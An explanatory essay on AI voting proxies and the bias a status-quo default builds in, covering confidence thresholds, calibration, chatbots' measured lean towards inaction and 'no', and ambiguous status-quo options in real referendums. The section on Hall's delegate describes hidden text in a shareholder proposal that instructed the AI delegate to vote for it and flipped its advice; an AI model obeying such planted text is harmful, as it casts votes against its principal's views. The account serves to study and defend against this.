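# Status-quo defaults for AI voting proxies and the bias they build in

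## AI voting proxies and the problem of the silent voter

An AI voting proxy is software that votes, or prepares a vote, on behalf of one person, called its principal. The software keeps a record of the principal's views, drawn from questionnaires, conversations and past votes, and works out which answer to a new question the record supports. Sometimes the vote is about to close and the record supports no answer, because the principal has never mentioned the subject or has said things that point both ways. The designer has to decide in advance what the software does then, and one simple rule is to vote for the status quo.

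### From voting avatars to personal proxies

The idea of such a proxy predates the chatbots that now make it look practical. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) proposed "voting avatars", autonomous programs that would debate and vote on each citizen's behalf. Grandi, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, wanted to remedy low turnout. Direct democracy requires informed opinions on more questions than people have time to study, and many don't vote as a result. When Madrid held an electronic vote on renovating one of its main squares, only 8% of eligible voters took part.

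His paper includes a short story about Sylvia, who receives the day's political agenda each morning and ignores it on most days. By then her avatar has searched the internet for opinions, consulted influential avatars and drafted her votes. It has learned from the votes she casts herself every month, her email and social media, and her corrections. One evening she finds that it has suggested a vote against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, based on dubious sources she had opened out of curiosity. Correcting it takes five minutes of discussion. The story treats Sylvia's inattention as normal, always gives the avatar enough material to guess from, and includes no rule for what it should do without that material.

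*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and co-authors, 2026) later tested whether the guessing is feasible. It used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a set of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models (programs that generate text by predicting likely continuations) on some of these choices and tested them on the rest. The models predicted a volunteer's choices better than a rule that gives every left-wing voter all of Lula's proposals and every right-wing voter all of Bolsonaro's. The benchmark is modest, but the result shows that a person's past choices can carry information beyond party.

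The fullest popular account is AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from *Rewiring Democracy* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. If past behaviour clearly indicates the principal's position on a new ballot question, their proxy need not consult the principal. If it cannot determine the position with confidence, it asks the principal, who sets how often it may do so. Most of the account concerns a tool that helps a person to vote; Schneier and Sanders describe authorising the software to vote by itself as "far more speculative".

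Grandi's avatar guesses the voter's preference, and Schneier and Sanders's proxy asks the voter, but neither account includes a status-quo default. That rule applies when the guess is too weak and the voter doesn't answer.

### What exists in late 2026

People use AI for advice in public elections. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before the British local elections in May, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot compared candidates by criteria he chose but would not tell him how to vote, and he still has to cast the ballot himself.

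No jurisdiction appears to let software vote on a person's behalf. Some places accept human proxies, but that doesn't mean a program could take the human's place. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *proxy voting*, Nova Scotia lets citizens who expect to be absent vote by proxy, and Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut also allow proxy voting. *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting*, an essay from the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses practical and constitutional hurdles to delegated voting in general, and Grandi left open the legal status of decisions by avatars.

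Software that acts while its user is away does exist outside public elections. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where each user's agent interviews the user, then joins online deliberations and ranks statements the group might agree on. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

Software casts binding votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose digital token holders vote on how to govern shared funds or software. One provider, Event Horizon, serves the Arbitrum DAO. According to its *Technical specifications*, every registered agent receives the full text of each new proposal and its user's stored instructions. The agent votes for or against the proposal, or abstains, and publishes its reasons, whether or not the user is online. Event Horizon then casts the whole pool's votes for the winning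 side. Users can override their agents at any time, according to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative*, a proposal on Arbitrum's forum. Replies to the proposal were mixed. One member objected that a person who votes wrongly at least bears responsibility for it, and would accept AI only as an assistant.

Shareholder voting lies somewhere in between. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, for voting on $7 trillion of client assets, and Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, describe applying an investor's voting policy across thousands of ballot items. Those systems serve institutions. A proxy for each small investor is still a proposal. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes it because few investors vote when funds give them the choice. Retail voting programmes,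 in which small shareholders leave a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, are closer to a status-quo default than anything in public elections.

### Silence, and what a proxy can do with it

A silent principal is one whose view on a given question the proxy cannot state with enough confidence. The principal may have no view, be undecided, or have a firm view that never reached the record. Some may have withheld their view on purpose. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models group members who decide strategically how much of their preferences to reveal to their AI representatives. The same person can be silent on water rates and clear on schools. Where the principal has stated a view, or the proxy infers one with enough confidence, the result is an expressed vote.

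When a voter has expressed no view, the designer can accept weaker evidence and let the proxy infer one anyway. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) does this for groups that vote repeatedly, using models that learn an absent member's preferences from that member's past votes. The method assumes that preferences stay stable, which the paper acknowledges is often untrue. A more serious problem is that a language model can always produce an answer, whether or not the record supports one. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from stored memory alone were more similar to one another (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. This suggests that the model's own leanings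 were filling gaps in the record, though only 33 opinions came from interviews and the comparison cannot establish the cause.

Asking the voter avoids that danger but uses up the time the proxy was meant to save. Schneier and Sanders imagine future ballots with hundreds of items. If a proxy asked about a quarter of them, the voter would soon stop answering.

A proxy can also abstain. When Habermolt's agents act on their own initiative, they join only the deliberations for which they rate their memory of the user as sufficient. Event Horizon's agents have three choices, one of which is to abstain.

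A proxy can also vote by a fixed rule. In the UOMI Network, a blockchain project that *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites, agents cast token-holders' votes according to preset rules. Such a rule need not favour the status quo. The *Columbia Law Review* essay considers a default straight ticket, a vote for all of one party's candidates. Habermolt uses a neutral rule. When someone adds a new statement to a deliberation, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent next looks at it.

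The status-quo default is a fixed rule that a proxy votes for the status-quo option whenever its principal is silent. The status-quo option is the one the proxy treats as leaving things as they are, though rejecting a proposal does not always leave things as they are. In practice, a designer would probably have the proxy infer the principal's preference where it can, ask where it cannot, and use the default only when the principal does not answer.

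### A bias, an effect and a rule

The rule's name can be confused with two ideas from psychology and economics. One is status-quo bias, a person's tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. If a town votes on closing its high street to cars, a resident shows this bias by opposing the plan mainly because cars have always driven there.

The default effect is the increase in an option's uptake that comes from making it the outcome when people do nothing. If a town enrols every household in a parking scheme and lets people opt out, more households will probably end up in it than if each had to sign up.

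A status-quo default makes a proxy vote against change when a resident hasn't stated a preference, whether or not residents are themselves biased toward the status quo. If a resident wants her street closed to cars but has never told her proxy, it will vote against a plan to close it. A large number of default votes is therefore no evidence that residents like traffic. A finding that people prefer what they already have would not by itself show that a proxy should vote that way for them.

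If a vendor ships its proxies with the status-quo default switched on, users will tend to leave it on because of the default effect, and a product manager's choice will determine the votes of people who never opened the settings menu.

### The case for the rule

None of these writers defends the status-quo default by name, but several of their arguments point towards it.

The most familiar argument for a status-quo default is caution. People know roughly what is wrong with the existing arrangement, while a new one may fail in unforeseen ways, so a proxy that doesn't know what its principal wants risks less by voting no. This argument is stronger if AI greatly increases the number of proposals. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that generative AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting of laws and tailoring persuasion to each voter,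 and that the result could be instability. He proposes watermarks on AI content, public-interest platforms and independent audits. Proxies that vote no when they lack instructions would also make these initiatives harder to pass. But caution favours the status quo only when keeping it is safe, which is not the case for a town with a failing flood wall.

Voters can also reverse a rejection more easily than some approvals. They can vote again on a rejected plan to demolish a theatre, but they cannot bring back a demolished one. The strength of this argument depends on how soon they can vote again. Schneier and Sanders point out that the sponsors of a failed initiative may have to wait years for another attempt, so for them a rejection is close to final. The argument would be stronger under the constant voting that proxies might bring about than it is now.

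The predictability of a status-quo default is easier to defend, because a principal can learn the whole rule in one sentence and foresee what the proxy will do with any gap in its record. Inference by a language model is not predictable in this way. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the positions and priorities of 6,022 German voters on three issues and asked it to recommend a party. Its recommendation matched a standard calculation of the closest party for just under 70% of them, but it recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the calculation did and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza could not trace the reason. A status-quo default is more heavily biased than Gemini, since it tilts every silent vote in one direction, but the principal can see the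 bias and switch it off.

A fixed rule is also harder to manipulate. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist gave a language model his views on corporate governance and asked it about a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended the vote he would have cast. After he added text to the proposal that no human reader could see, it recommended the opposite. If a proxy always votes no when its principal is silent, hidden text cannot influence that step. But such a rule would not have applied in his case, because his delegate had a record of his views and reached a confident answer. An attacker could also target the earlier steps, where the software decides whether a principal is silent and which option is the status quo.

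The last reason is moral. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people's preferences take shape partly through the process of deciding, and that software which infers them should guide discussion and never produce binding decisions. They are writing about summaries of what a whole group wants, but the concern also applies to one person's ballot. Voting yes for someone who has said nothing invents consent to a change, though voting no also attributes to them a view they haven't expressed. A designer who only wanted to avoid doing either would have the proxy abstain. The moral argument supports a vote for the status quo only if change requires people's positive consent and keeping things as they are does not, or if the principal understood the rule and chose it.

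### The reference ballot

An example shows how much that further step can affect the result. Suppose a thousand people each have an AI voting proxy, and a proposal for change passes if it gets more votes for than against. Of these people, 350 express support for the change, 250 express opposition and 400 are silent.

If the proxies of the 400 silent principals abstain, the change passes by 350 votes to 250. If they follow the status-quo default, they vote against the change and it fails by 650 to 350, although nobody's opinion is different. The default raises the majority that the change needs among people who expressed a view, and raises it further as the share of silent principals grows.

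## How a proxy decides that a voter's view is unknown

On the reference ballot, proxies classified 400 principals as silent. The principals did not describe themselves that way, and proxies with different settings would have classified more or fewer people as silent.

In one simple design for yes-or-no questions, the proxy estimates the probability *p* that its principal favours the change, which leaves 1 − *p* for the status quo. The designer chooses a confidence threshold between 0.5 and 1. The proxy votes for the change if *p* reaches the threshold, votes against it if 1 − *p* does, and otherwise labels the principal silent. With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.83 leads to a vote for the change, 0.12 leads to a vote against it, and 0.6 leads to neither. A threshold of 0.5 leaves nobody silent, because one of the two options always has a probability of at least 0.5.

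### What the threshold does to the count

Suppose the thousand proxies differ in how sure they are of the likelier option: 95% sure for 300 principals, 85% for another 300, 75% for 200, 65% for 100 and 55% for the last 100. Suppose also that these figures are accurate, so the proxies misjudge 5% of the first group, 15% of the second, and so on. The table shows what happens as the designer raises the threshold. Its last column assumes that silent principals have preferences and split evenly, so a vote for the status quo is wrong for half of them.

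| Confidence threshold | Expressed votes | Wrong expressed votes | Silent principals | All wrong votes under a status-quo default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 900 | 145 | 100 | 195 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 110 | 200 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 60 | 400 | 260 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 15 | 700 | 365 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the reference ballot has 400 silent principals. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts wrong expressed votes from 190 to 60, which is a gain if the silent proxies abstain. If they vote for the status quo, total wrong votes rise from 190 to 260, because the default is wrong for 200 of the silent principals and the proxies' guesses would have been wrong for only 130. The default could at best match the guesses, and only if every guess already favored the status quo. The threshold can also decide the result. On these assumptions, the change passes by 550 to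 450 at 0.5 and fails by 650 to 350 at 0.8, although the proxies have the same information about their principals in both cases.

Under a status-quo default, the threshold affects the vote only when the principal probably supports the change. With a threshold of 0.8, a proxy that is 70% sure of its principal's view votes against the change whether it thinks the principal supports or opposes it. The proxy therefore votes for the change if *p* reaches the threshold and against it otherwise.

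Requiring high confidence before voting for a change can be sensible if a mistaken vote for change does more harm than a mistaken vote against it. If it does *w* times as much harm, the proxy should vote for the change only when *p*, its estimated probability that the voter supports the change, exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). Equal harms give a threshold of 0.5. A product team that picks 0.8 because it sounds prudent is also treating a mistaken vote for change as four times as bad as a mistaken vote against it.

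### How well current systems predict votes

The invented proxies in the table are right 81% of the time when all of them vote. Accuracy in published tests of real systems ranges from slightly above that figure to far below it.

Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian experiment, first reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), used 8,719 choices between two policies, made by 267 volunteers. The best of the six models, all from 2023 and 2024, was Llama 2, which predicted 76.7% of the test choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained the models on choices by half of the volunteers and tested them on choices by the other half, so no model had data on earlier choices by the people it was predicting. Each prediction was based on a profile of traits such as age, sex, education and political orientation. Anything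 the models could predict beyond what party indicated therefore came from patterns in other people's choices. This makes the test more like a proxy starting to represent someone new than one that has represented the same person for years.

All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the training data. If a proxy's confidence figures reflect that difference, a proxy with a single threshold will treat the views of conservatives and non-graduates as unknown more often, and the default will decide more of their votes. If the figures don't reflect it, the proxy will cast more wrong votes for those groups instead.

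In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had six language models fill in ballots based on the personal traits of real voters. Some had voted in the American national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and others in a 2023 vote on how to spend part of the budget of Aarau, a Swiss town. The study scored each AI ballot by how often it agreed with the person's own on pairs of options. The average agreement was 84.5% for the American elections, 28% for a hypothetical Aarau ballot in a survey, and under 6% for the ballot that Aarau residents actually cast.

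Aarau's voters had many projects to choose from, so some of that fall comes from the harder format. But an American presidential vote is also unusually easy to predict, since a person's political outlook nearly determines it. A town's vote on water rates has two options, like the presidential vote, but party may predict it as poorly as it predicted votes on Aarau's projects.

Better models may not close the gap. A neural network trained on the same personal traits did slightly better than the language models, the newest of which came out in early 2025, so the limit probably lies in what the traits reveal about a voter. When Majumdar and colleagues withheld residents' stated preferences for types of project, the match fell by 18.1%, more than when they withheld any other information. They also found that AI votes did more to restore a representative result when they stood in for likely abstainers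 than for randomly chosen voters. The researchers identified likely abstainers from survey answers about digital skills, political engagement and trust. These people had in fact voted, which allowed the researchers to score the predictions, but people who really stay at home may be harder to predict.

The method in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* comes closer to a personal proxy because it learns from the absent member's own past votes. Each option has a score on five features, such as cost or feasibility. The delegate estimates how much weight its voter gives each feature and how high the weighted total must be before the voter approves an option. In simulations from 2025, groups of 20 voters chose among five options over 50 rounds. With delegates, influence was spread about as evenly as under full attendance until members missed more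 than half of the votes. When members hardly ever voted, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from.

These results include no accuracy figure for real people, and the simulated voters decided using the same kind of formula that the delegates were estimating. The delegates also never treat a voter's view as unknown. Their formula gives the probability that the voter would approve an option, and a delegate approves the option whether that probability is 51% or 99%. A designer could add a confidence threshold without changing the rest of the method.

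### Calibration, and questions the voter never considered

A threshold works as intended only if the proxy's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true. Suppose the proxies in the table report 95% confidence for their best-known 300 principals but are right about only 75% of them. A threshold of 0.9 then lets through 75 wrong votes instead of 15, and nobody could tell from the count. Proxies that report too little confidence label as silent some people whose views they could have represented.

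A proxy can be calibrated even if it has no information about its principal. If 60% of a town supports a new library, a proxy that reports 60% for every resident is perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.8, it labels all of them silent. If support is 85%, the same proxy reports 85% for everyone, clears the threshold, and votes for the library on behalf of people it has no individual information about. A designer who thinks an expressed vote should rest on the principal's own record needs a second test that checks where the evidence came from.

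A designer can check a proxy's calibration by hiding some of the principal's past votes and comparing them with the proxy's predictions. This works for subjects the principal has voted on, but a resident who has never thought about fluoride in the water supply has no past vote to hide. The model will still estimate her view from what people like her tend to think, and the estimate may describe those people well. Nobody can check whether it describes her until she has considered the question, and by then she may have an opinion that she didn't have when the proxy voted.

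An accuracy score of 77% or 84% does not measure how often a system would recognise that a person has no view. The Brazilian data record choices that volunteers made, and the American and Swiss data record choices that voters made. Every item therefore has a right answer, and a system loses nothing by always answering.

The software around a model can hide uncertainty too. In the experiments behind *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to answer a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to choose one of the options and recorded the reply, which made the answers comparable with people's. A voting program that accepts only "for" or "against" would also discard a model's refusals, including any that reflect a lack of evidence about the voter.

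### Hall's delegate

Confidence is an even weaker guide when someone with an interest in the result writes the text that the proxy reads. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes using hidden text to reverse his own delegate's advice on a Microsoft proposal, which he had chosen because it was divisive. The delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and had reproduced even his reasoning before he tampered with the text. In the hidden message, he called the proposal a plain request for transparency, claimed that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported it, and told the AI to vote for it. Hall says current models often detect such text, but this one missed it.

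To test accuracy on more than a single proposal, Hall instructed Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to follow the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise shareholders on voting. He compared the model's recommendations with ISS's own on 35 real proposals. With the right instructions, they agreed on more than 90%. He seems to have adjusted the instructions on the same 35 proposals, so the figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, and small changes in wording changed it noticeably. He also reversed the recommendation on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by adding a visible section that called the subject a priority for institutional investors.

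Hall didn't record how confident his delegates were, so his test cannot show whether a confidence threshold would have stopped the reversed votes. He recommends that AI companies warn users when a small change of wording flips a recommendation. A proxy could similarly try several wordings of the question and treat the voter's view as unknown unless the answers agree.

Such a check would probably catch many inconsistencies. Majumdar and colleagues compared the preferences implied by different ballot formats, such as approving projects or dividing points among them. People's preferences agreed across formats 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% for the three language models with reported figures. Rewording the question would not help against a hidden message that stays in the proposal each time, so the software would have to remove invisible text first.

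### The model's own pull towards "no"

Language models appear to make some errors that all favour the same side of a question. Over a thousand ballots, these errors add up, whereas errors on both sides would partly cancel out.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024. The first experiment compared the models' answers to 22 moral dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. In dilemmas where weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the example closest to a ballot question. When the researchers asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models were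 more likely to recommend keeping the status quo.

The models also tended to answer "no", whether that meant acting or not acting. In an experiment with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, researchers asked about doing something and then about not doing it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

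Chatbot training seems to cause both leanings. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the leanings in the one its developers had tuned for conversation, but not in the version without that tuning or in Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. A proxy built by giving a chatbot instructions is therefore more likely to have these leanings than one trained on actual votes, though the researchers tested the models on dilemmas, not ballots.

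*CogBias* (2026) separates omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action, from status-quo bias, the tendency to favour the existing option. A proxy that leans towards inaction, towards answering "no" or towards the existing option would vote the same way on "Should the town close the high street to cars?", because a "no" means the town does nothing and the street stays as it is. These leanings no longer all produce the same vote when the ballot asks whether to keep an existing law, because a "no" then repeals it.

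Some of this pull might be legitimate in a proxy, since people also lean towards the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) holds that a model standing in for people should reproduce their biases at the same rate. By that standard, the chatbots in the 2025 experiments had too much omission bias and a bias towards "no" that people hardly share.

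Newer measurements find a weaker bias towards inaction in many models, but still find it in all of them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 moral dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it anyway. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction each time, even though its answers contradict each other on whether the friend should end the deer's suffering.

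Eight models, all released since mid-2024, chose inaction both times in 30% of the dilemmas on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In additional tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18% and Grok 4.3 in 12%. The researchers selected dilemmas likely to expose the bias, and on a random sample the average for the eight models was about 17%. Larger models showed the bias less often than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2025 experiments, chose inaction both times in only 6% of the dilemmas, which suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on the test.

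The obvious remedies are unreliable. When Lee and colleagues told the models to first imagine the same situation with the default reversed, the average rate rose from 30% to 57%. Asking them to reason step by step cut it to 14%, but raised the share of dilemmas in which they chose to intervene both times from 6% to 14%. A designer who corrects for status-quo bias may therefore introduce some bias towards change.

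In a voting proxy, the pull acts as a default, but unlike a status-quo default, it doesn't appear in the principals' settings. Suppose it lowers every estimate of support for a change by 0.1, and the proxy needs 0.8 confidence in either direction to count a view as expressed. If a principal's record justifies an estimate of 0.85, the proxy estimates 0.75 and treats the principal as silent. If the record justifies 0.25, the proxy should treat the principal as silent, but it estimates 0.15 and records an expressed vote against the change.

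A proxy can test for the pull towards inaction by asking its model both whether the town should close the street and whether it should leave the street open. If the model answers "no" to both, the proxy can disregard the answers and treat the principal as silent. Under a status-quo default, it will then vote to leave the street open, which is how the pull would have made it vote anyway. The test therefore protects the principal only if the proxy responds to silence by abstaining or asking the principal.

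## Which option on the ballot is the status quo

When a proxy has classified its principal as silent, it can apply the status-quo default only if somebody has labeled one option as leaving things as they are. On the reference ballot, moving that label from the vote against the change to the vote for it turns a defeat by 650 to 350 into a win by 750 to 250.

The status quo option is obvious on most ballots. Renwick (2014) notes in *Don't trust your poll lead* that "Yes" in a referendum almost always means change, so a proxy that voted "No" for every principal who left no instructions would seldom fail to choose the status quo. The exceptions matter because proxies running the same software would all make the same mistake on the same ballot.

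### Five definitions

A designer could define the status-quo option in at least five ways. It could be the option that keeps the current rules, or the "No" answer. It could be the option that leads to the reversion point, which is what actually happens if voters reject the proposal. It could be the option that lets a process already under way continue. Or it could be the incumbent office-holder or party if they are on the ballot, and otherwise the answer they recommend.

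Any two of these definitions disagree on at least one of the three ballots in the table below. The first is an invented ballot in which a town votes on whether to keep its 30 km/h speed limit. The limit stays unless a majority votes "No", and the mayor wants to remove it. The second is California's Proposition 3 of November 2026. According to KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* (2026), it makes permanent the higher income-tax rates on the state's wealthiest residents, so "Yes" keeps the rates and "No" lets them expire. The third is France's 1992 vote on the Maastricht treaty, which created the European Union.

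| Definition | Keep the speed limit? | Make the tax rates permanent? | Ratify Maastricht? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force today | Yes | Yes | No |
| The "No" answer | No | No | No |
| Reversion point | Yes | No | No |
| Course events are on | Yes | No | Yes |
| Office-holder's side | No | Whichever the governor backs | Yes |

A single definition of the status quo can be ambiguous. A Californian taxpayer would probably say that the higher rates are the law, so "Yes" preserves it. A lawyer could say that the expiry date is also part of the law, so only "No" leaves the text unchanged. Early counts put "Yes" at 58.7%. A proxy that defaulted to the lawyer's reading would have voted "No" for people who had stated no preference, supporting a future tax cut that most voters rejected.

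### Laws that voters can veto or repeal

Californians can force a vote on a law that the state legislature has just passed by collecting signatures. The ballot question used to be whether to adopt the law, so "Yes" kept it and the people who had forced the vote campaigned for "No". The California Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments (2023) called this counterintuitive in its analysis of AB 421, a bill to change the wording. Under the enacted version (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), the question is whether the state should keep or overturn the law.

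The new wording may help people, but it could mislead a proxy into treating "keep" as the status quo. Under the bill as the committee described it, a challenged statute is suspended once officials confirm that the petition has enough signatures, and it stays suspended unless voters keep it. A vote to keep the law would therefore put a suspended law into effect.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the change for a related reason. In a statement quoted by Ballotpedia (2023), it argued that voters in these referendums take the legislature's place in considering a proposed statute, whereas under the new wording they would be second-guessing a decision already made. The two sides were in effect disputing whether the new law or the old one was the status quo. The old law remains in force while the new statute is suspended, which supports the Chamber's view.

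In Italy's repeal referendums, by contrast, "Yes" removes all or part of an existing law. The political scientists Fisher and Renwick report that in 1999, 91.5% of those who voted backed a change to the rules for electing parliament, but the result was invalid because turnout fell just short of half. "No" keeps the existing arrangement in both places, although it strikes down a law in California and saves one in Italy. A proxy that looked for the option that "keeps the law" would therefore identify the status quo correctly in Italy but not in California.

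The law in force can also change while a vote is pending. Missouri's legislature redrew the state's congressional districts in 2025, and opponents submitted signatures that December to force a referendum. They said the new map was frozen, but the Secretary of State's office would not say whether it agreed, according to WSFL's *Advocates say they have enough signatures to block Missouri gerrymandering* (2025). The state then used the new map in its August 2026 primary.

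CBS News' *Missouri's top court blocks new House map favoring Republicans* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Denny Hoskins, waited until the day of that primary to reject the petition. In September the Missouri Supreme Court overruled him and held that the new map had never taken effect. KBIA's *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A* (2026) reports that voters rejected the map in November by 62% to 38%. A proxy that looked up which map was in use would have labelled "Yes" the status quo in August and "No" in October.

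### Who sets the fallback

The reversion point matters more in political science than the other definitions because it affects what voters will accept. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled votes in which an agenda setter, such as a school board, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. They assume that the agenda setter wants the largest budget it can get. They define the status quo as the outcome if voters reject the proposal, and the law usually fixes this outcome in advance.

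Suppose five voters want to spend $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million on their schools. Each votes for whichever of two budgets is closer to the amount they want and, as in the paper, votes "Yes" if indifferent. If a rejected proposal leaves the schools with $8 million, the board can pass a budget of $12 million. The voter who wants $10 million is indifferent between the two and votes "Yes", as do the two who want more. If rejection leaves only $4 million, the board can pass $16 million. If it leaves nothing, the board can pass $20 million.

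If the middle voter's ideal budget is *m* and the reversion budget *r* is below *m*, the largest budget the board can get passed is 2*m* − *r*. Each dollar cut from the reversion budget raises that maximum by a dollar. If *r* is at or above *m*, no budget larger than *r* can pass.

Romer and Rosenthal took their main example from Oregon, where a school board could levy a certain amount without asking voters. The amount depended on the district's tax base in 1916, with 6% added for each year since, and in many districts it was zero. They also imagined a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to replace it. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a sum so large that every voter would have preferred to spend less.

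The model shows a problem with defining a proxy's status quo as the reversion point alone. Suppose the five voters' schools receive $10 million this year, the board proposes $16 million, and rejection would leave them with $4 million. Neither option keeps spending at its current level. A proxy that votes for the reversion point is voting for a 60% cut, which few people would consider the status quo.

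Default votes would also change how the board behaves. If two silent principals are added and their proxies vote for the fallback of $4 million, the board needs four votes out of seven. It must then win over the voter who wants $8 million, so the largest budget it can pass drops from $16 million to $12 million. A board that knows about the default would stay within that limit, but if it misjudges and asks for $16 million, the schools get $4 million, which four of the five voters like less than this year's budget.

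Such misjudgements are impossible in the 1978 model, which assumes full turnout and a setter that knows every voter's preferences. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) later considered uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. A real board facing thousands of proxies would have to guess how many principals were silent.

### When campaigners dispute the fallback

Renwick uses the term "reversion point reversal" for a campaign that persuades voters that the existing situation cannot last. A "No" then looks like the more uncertain choice, and cautious voters move towards "Yes". He gives the example of European countries that rejected an EU treaty and then voted on it again, after warnings that a second "No" could endanger their position in the Union. Campaigners in four countries that voted on joining the EU in 1994 argued that isolation was becoming dangerous. In Scotland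 in 2014, the First Minister, Alex Salmond, presented independence as a way to protect the National Health Service from cuts made in London.

It is hard to tell how much effect such arguments have. Denmark rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992, with 49.3% in favour, and approved it in 1993, with 56.8%, but the second proposal added exemptions. Renwick thinks that most late deciders in Scotland chose the security of the status quo after all.

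When "No" may be the vote for change, the proxy has to decide whose description of the fallback to believe. If engineers expect a flood wall to fail within a year, a "No" vote on fixing it is a vote for change, but a campaign leaflet that makes the same claim about a country's future is one side's argument. If the proxy relies on such material to label the options, a campaigner can win the default votes without persuading any voters. Andrew Hall reversed his delegate's advice in a similar way, by adding text to a proposal.

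Two disputed cases come from a dataset of 268 national referendums that Fisher and Renwick published just before Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the EU. They invited corrections, and readers objected to how they had coded some of the votes.

In 2015, Greece held a referendum on the terms of a bailout from its international lenders. Fisher and Renwick treated accepting the terms as change, and 38.7% of voters accepted them. A reader replied that accepting them meant proceeding as before, while rejecting them came close to leaving the euro. The Greek government, which had campaigned for "No", soon agreed to a deal much like the one voters had rejected. The actual reversion point was therefore another bailout. Nobody could have known that from the ballot paper, so a proxy would have had no sound basis for labelling either answer the status quo.

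The other was the French vote on Maastricht, in which 51% voted "Yes". Fisher and Renwick coded "Yes" as change. A reader pointed out that many people at the time saw "No" as the break, because the ruling party and the main opposition leaders backed the treaty as the next step in European integration. That reader is treating the course events were on as the status quo. But the treaty was not yet in force, and a French rejection would have left the earlier treaties in place, so "No" is the better choice of status quo for a proxy. Recoding a few votes would have little effect on Fisher and Renwick's averages over hundreds of referendums, but a proxy that mislabels a referendum casts every default vote in it for the wrong side.

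Chile's two recent constitutional votes are easier to label. In 2022, about 62% of voters rejected a draft written by an elected convention. In 2023, about 56% rejected a more conservative draft by a different body. Both times, rejection kept the constitution that dates from 1980, so a status-quo default would have voted to reject. But a designer who treated the process already under way as the status quo could have chosen approval in 2022, because nearly four-fifths of voters had asked for a new constitution two years earlier. The expected result of rejection also differed slightly between the two votes. President Gabriel Boric said before the first that a rejection would lead to another attempt, and after the second he ruled out a third during his term.

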